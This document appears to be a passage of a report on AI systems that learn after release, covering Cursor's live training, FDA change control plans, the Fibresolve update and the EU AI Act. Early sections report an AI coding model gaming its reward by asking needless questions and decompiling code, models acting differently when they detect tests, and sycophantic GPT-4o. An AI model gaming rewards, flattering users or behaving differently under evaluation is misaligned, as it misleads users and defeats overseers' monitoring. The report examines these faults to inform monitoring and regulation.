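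Cursor's five-hour cycle also leaves a gap between training and release, which Cursor uses for regression tests. Automated alignment tests could run then too. It is harder to fit in the kind of testing that raised doubts about GPT-4o, in which experienced people talk to a model until something seems odd to them. The shop could let its assistant learn every night but release a new version only once a week, after a clerk has spent an afternoon talking to it.

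### Should users meet the faults first?

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes exploits easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, with no outside check on the result. Real users want their work done and react badly when the model cheats, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. Another reason to distrust simulations is that, according to Cassano, models can sometimes tell when they are in an artificial environment and behave differently there, trying tricks that earn more reward.

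The two Composer exploits only partly support this. Cursor designed its reward to include users' dissatisfaction in training, but in both cases the model found a way around it. Cursor discovered the needless questions through a count it kept separately. Developers can keep such counts in a simulation too, and monitoring tools detected Composer 2.5 decompiling Java code during simulated training. Good monitoring may therefore matter more than whether the users are real.

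Users are also poor at exposing faults they enjoy. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o in the A/B test liked it. Some users want a system to fail. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter within a day of its launch in March 2016, after people prompted it to post racist messages.

Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied the computing infrastructure for Composer's training, pointed out in the same podcast that a failed attempt in simulation wastes some computer time, while a failed attempt with a live user spoils a real person's work. A simulation can also repeat a task 16 or 128 times to measure how often the model succeeds, whereas a live user normally gives it only one attempt. For these reasons, Cursor first teaches its models to reason and use tools in simulation, and releases them to learn from users only once they are already good.

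How much live learning is acceptable depends on whom a mistake would harm. Within minutes, a programmer can see that a tool call failed, undo a bad edit and complain. Someone in a mental health crisis may not recognise that a chatbot's encouragement is a fault, and fixing the chatbot later does not undo the conversation. Cursor's argument is fairly convincing for code that a programmer reviews, but much less so for advice that people act on alone. For refunds, a shop can get some of the benefit at little risk by running the system on real requests without acting on its outputs.

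The published record probably makes live learning look more manageable than it is. Cursor described two exploits, both already fixed, in a post recommending the method. OpenAI explained the goblins only after people had found its instruction against them in a published file, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts. Companies have little reason to write about faults they can't explain or haven't fixed, and nobody can write about faults that went unnoticed.

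The faults that came to light were easy to notice. A falling rate of edits shows up on a chart, and people readily notice flattery and goblins. If a coding model had instead begun to leave a security hole in one project out of 500, its users might have kept the code and rated it highly, and nobody might have found the hole until an attack months later. To find out how often that happens, someone outside the company would have to test a random sample of past versions, including those nobody complained about. This would only be possible if the company had kept them.

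## What medical device and European rules require of learning systems

Cursor and OpenAI could largely decide for themselves what to test before an update and what to publish afterwards, but a company that sells diagnostic software usually needs a regulator's permission first. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new application, so a diagnostic tool that keeps learning would normally need one each time its learning changed it significantly.

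### Predetermined change control plans

A 2022 US law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its device application, listing the changes it intends to make later and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists what will change. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*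 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

The refund assistant is not a medical device, but the shop could write its limits in the same format.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA wants to know | What the shop might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change, how often it happens, and whether it is automatic and the same for everyone | Better wording of replies, updated automatically each night for all customers |
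| Protocol: data | Where new data come from, who decides the right answer, and how test cases stay separate | Clerks' corrections to wording; new test cases that never enter the training set |
| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the model may change and what triggers training | All the weights, every night |
| Protocol: evaluation | Measures, pass marks and statistical tests | No wrong refunds in the number of tests that the lifetime budget requires |
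| Protocol: update procedure | Release, notice to users, monitoring and conditions for rollback | Release each morning; rollback after two blocked refunds in a week |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks, including bias | Clearer replies; a risk that more requests go to staff |

Some of the FDA's recommendations address known weaknesses in approval rules. A manufacturer should compare each new version of a device with both the original and the latest modified version, which helps prevent bio-creep, where small accepted losses in performance add up over successive versions. Most AI devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer of the new device must compare it with the version from before those changes. But once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application,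 that version can become the standard for comparison, so the standard can still slip over time.

The agency also asks how a manufacturer that reuses test cases will keep its developers from learning too much about them. It asks whether the manufacturer will run earlier patients' data through the new version and tell those patients if the result differs in a way that matters for their care.

A predetermined change control plan moves much of the checking from the FDA to the manufacturer. The FDA reviews the method beforehand, but the company runs the tests, keeps the results in its own records and decides whether the update has passed. The main safeguard is legal enforcement. A device that departs from its authorised plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, so the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

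### Changes outside the intended use

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, the medical purpose for which the FDA authorised it. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows updates that retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that the share of unstable patients it detects stays within a stated margin of the original version's.

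The FDA then imagines that retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict instability before it begins, and that the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer has to apply again because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another example, a tool that analyses skin lesions may run on new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications, but it needs a new application to use a heat-sensing camera or be offered directly to patients.

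A medical device's intended use limits it much as an operational design domain limits a driverless car. But a hospital can give a tool meant for specialists to a junior doctor without any change in the software.

### Automatic updates and local versions

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) must make clear whether a person approves each update or software installs it automatically. The FDA also calls automatic updating "continuous learning". The agency will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers set limits on those updates. None of its six worked examples involves software approving its own update. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) likewise cautions that a PCCP is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

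Updates can also be global, with the same new version for everyone, or local. In the FDA's example of a local update, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned. The manufacturer has to explain in its plan which local conditions justify a different version, and should use the product's labelling to tell each site about its own version.

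Local versions of a model quickly run short of test cases. A hospital might treat only 30 patients with the relevant condition in a year. Even if its model handled all 30 correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

### When an update misses its criteria

The plan should require the manufacturer to record any failure and not release the failed update. The FDA allows a repeat test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, say, a damaged file spoiled the first test, but every repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck, so the manufacturer should decide beforehand which causes would justify a repeat.

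The manufacturer also can't change the test to get an update through. In a second version of the ventilator example, it makes exactly the change it planned but has to use a different method of establishing the right answers, and for that reason alone it needs a new application. Changes to the plan itself also generally need the FDA's permission.

### The Fibresolve update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a 2026 study by Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, describes a real update under such a plan. The updated software, Fibresolve, is made by IMVARIA, where some of the researchers work. It analyses CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The disease is difficult to tell apart from more than 200 similar ones, and doctors sometimes have to remove lung tissue surgically to be sure.

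The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with its plan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a deep breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

IMVARIA had specified in advance what kind of change was permitted and how it would be tested. Version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. IMVARIA also had to show that neither measure was more than 10 percentage points lower than version 1's.

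Both versions then diagnosed the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 with the disease and 217 with other lung diseases. Because the test was paired, neither version could do better by getting easier cases.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease recognised | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
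| Patients without it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, because both intervals lie well above −10. The test did not prove that it was better, since both intervals also include zero. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If they were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in nine. Among patients whose lung capacity was nearly normal, both versions recognised only 11.8% of those who had the disease.

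The 10-point margin is wide. A version could lose almost 10 points of sensitivity, missing nearly a quarter of the patients that version 1 recognises, and still count as no worse. The FDA recommends also comparing later versions with version 1, which would stop such losses from adding up.

Reusing the same patients is acceptable for a single planned comparison, but these 300 will become less informative if the company tests one new version after another on them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation on new patients.

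People updated Fibresolve by retraining a locked model, testing it and replacing the old version. The model did not learn during use. They trained the new part on the same group of patients as version 1, so the update contained nothing learned from patients seen after release.

Learning every night would be difficult for such a tool in any case, because it would have to wait months for reliable answers. In this group of patients, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. A faster signal, such as whether the doctor agreed with the software, would be less reliable, since the software's suggestion may have influenced the doctor.

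### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, only 15 plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 combined, so the researchers probably counted differently.

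Dabek and colleagues call the low number a missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet. Some manufacturers may have no change in mind that they can describe precisely enough.

Automatic learning appears to be much rarer than planned updates. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, notes that manufacturers generally lock their AI devices once the devices are authorised. Any later change, even one within an authorised plan, goes through controlled validation. The FDA's guidance allows for continuous learning, but practical experience comes mainly from locked models.

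Even a locked model can become less accurate when patients or scanners change, and the FDA may not find out. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline is not a reportable event, so the agency's adverse event database can't capture it. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has asked the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers for this, according to the Congressional Research Service.

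### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers systems that keep learning, but its main requirements for them apply only to high-risk systems. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. It can also have one of the uses listed in the Act, such as deciding which emergency calls to answer first. An assistant that handles refunds probably fits neither description.

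Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

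Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, regard this as a form of PCCP. How much the exemption permits depends on how specific the description must be. A provider could write that its system "will improve through feedback", which would cover almost any change and make the exemption meaningless. A useful description would state what the system may learn from and how far its answers may change, as learning limits do.

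The definition of a substantial modification also gives providers a reason to test every update. Suppose retraining makes a hospital's triage system less accurate for elderly patients. Whether the system needs a new assessment depends on whether it still complies, and the provider can't know that without measuring its accuracy for those patients.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later receives. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

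A hospital alarm for dangerous infections could develop such a loop. Suppose it correctly identifies 100 patients, and early treatment prevents 60 of them from getting worse. If the system learns each night only from who got worse, it will count those 60 alarms as false. It will then become less likely to raise an alarm for similar patients because the earlier alarms worked. The provider could break the loop by having doctors decide from the full records which patients had an infection.

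Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to plan how it will monitor the system after sale, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life to check whether it still complies. The Act leaves the statistical method to the provider, so two companies could follow Article 72 and take very different amounts of time to notice the same fault.

These high-risk requirements do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment adopted in July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some of the requirements where medical device law already gives equivalent protection. Freyer and colleagues report that the Commission has until August 2027 to specify these limits, so a manufacturer planning a learning device today can't be sure which rules will apply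 to it.

### Plans for changes nobody can foresee

Under Europe's medical device law, an update to an AI device may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues find that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform that would introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, which will probably happen in 2027 or 2028.

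Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device manufacturer Philips, welcome the plans but consider them insufficient. A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer anticipates when it applies, and developers of innovative devices often can't foresee what they will want to change. The plans also don't suit a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new data, or an agent that consults a medical database that changes daily. Experience in the United States suggests that even for foreseeable changes, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

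This criticism is correct about what plans can cover, but it is a weaker argument for allowing unforeseen changes without review, because nobody has designed tests for them. The software that unexpectedly learned to predict instability might have been useful, but doctors who trusted its untested predictions could have treated healthy people.

Manufacturers could gain some flexibility by specifying limits on a system's behaviour without listing every future change to its weights. For example, a plan could let a model learn from any newly confirmed diagnosis, as long as the model's accuracy in each group of patients stayed above a fixed level on fresh test cases. The FDA's suggestion to set boundaries for automatic updates is compatible with this approach. It would work for a device with one narrow task, where the manufacturer can list the patient groups and the possible errors. An agent that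 can search any medical article and recommend any treatment would have too many of both to list.

The Commission also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which manufacturers can try adaptive systems under supervision for a limited time. These trials could produce evidence about unforeseen changes before a system goes on general sale. However, a one-year trial can't show how a device will behave in its third year, and Freyer and colleagues note that sandboxes are not meant for authorising new technology on a large scale.

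### General-purpose models

All these plans depend on an intended use, which determines which patients to test on and which changes need new permission. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit. People ask the same chatbot about taxes, code and medical worries, so its developer can't assemble a representative test set as IMVARIA did with CT scans. A chatbot's new abilities are also harder to control, because users can discover and rely on them even if the developer never mentions them. In the FDA's intensive-care example, by contrast, the manufacturer needs permission because it wants to advertise the ability to predict instability.

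Medical regulators have little experience with generative AI or large language models, even those that stay fixed after release. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, none of which used either. In March the FDA gave breakthrough status to RecovryAI's generative application for patients, but that status does not authorise its sale.

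In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that learning after release would weaken several kinds of AI regulation. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which serves as a rough measure of ability. That measure becomes less accurate if a model can gain abilities from its users. Audits before release also become less reliable, because a model might pass a test for dangerous biological knowledge and then acquire that knowledge while working in a university laboratory. Rules about how a company develops its models would not cover changes that happen after release.

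Some existing rules require developers to report again after a model changes. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Computing power used in later training also counts towards the law's threshold. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published the same year, calls for developers of models that pose systemic risk to update their safety reports when further training materially changes a model's capabilities.

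Such rules suit a developer that releases a few distinct versions a year. They are harder to apply to nightly learning, because each night's update may be too small to count as substantial even if a year of updates transforms the model. A regulator could close this gap by requiring a full evaluation at fixed intervals.

#### Who is responsible for a changed model?

Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through daily use. The original developer knows the most about how to prevent this change but no longer controls what the model learns, and the agent who caused it knows the least.

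Under medical device rules, a manufacturer that wants its device to adapt to each hospital has to include those local changes in its plan, and remains responsible for carrying them out safely. A similar rule for insurance software would place that responsibility on whoever designed the learning process and sold it for that purpose. In this example, that is the software company, which can limit what the model learns from agents and test it for discrimination.

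Khan and Saeed explain that, under the AI Act, a company takes on the duties of a high-risk provider if it builds a medical product on a general-purpose model and sells it under its own name. The original developer must supply the information the company needs, but the company may have no practical way to obtain it, especially from a developer outside Europe. The developer may also retrain the model, changing the product's medical advice without the company doing anything.

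Khan and Saeed recommend making the documentation a condition of the purchase contract. A company in this position should also ask for a fixed version of the model and enough notice to repeat its tests before a new version replaces it. Otherwise the company could follow its own change plan and still sell a product it has never tested.

Narrowing the use in this way doesn't help with a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer could still adopt the parts of a PCCP that don't depend on an intended use. It could list behaviour that learning must never change, such as refusing to help build weapons, and test every update against the original model. This would protect against known dangers, but not against harmful abilities that nobody thought to list.

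If every user had a personal copy of a model that kept learning, regulators might want to monitor individual copies continuously. Wilf-Townsend warns that this could seriously intrude on users' privacy, since it might mean examining what each copy had learned from its owner. The alternative is to regulate how developers allow their models to change, for example by limiting what a personal copy may learn.
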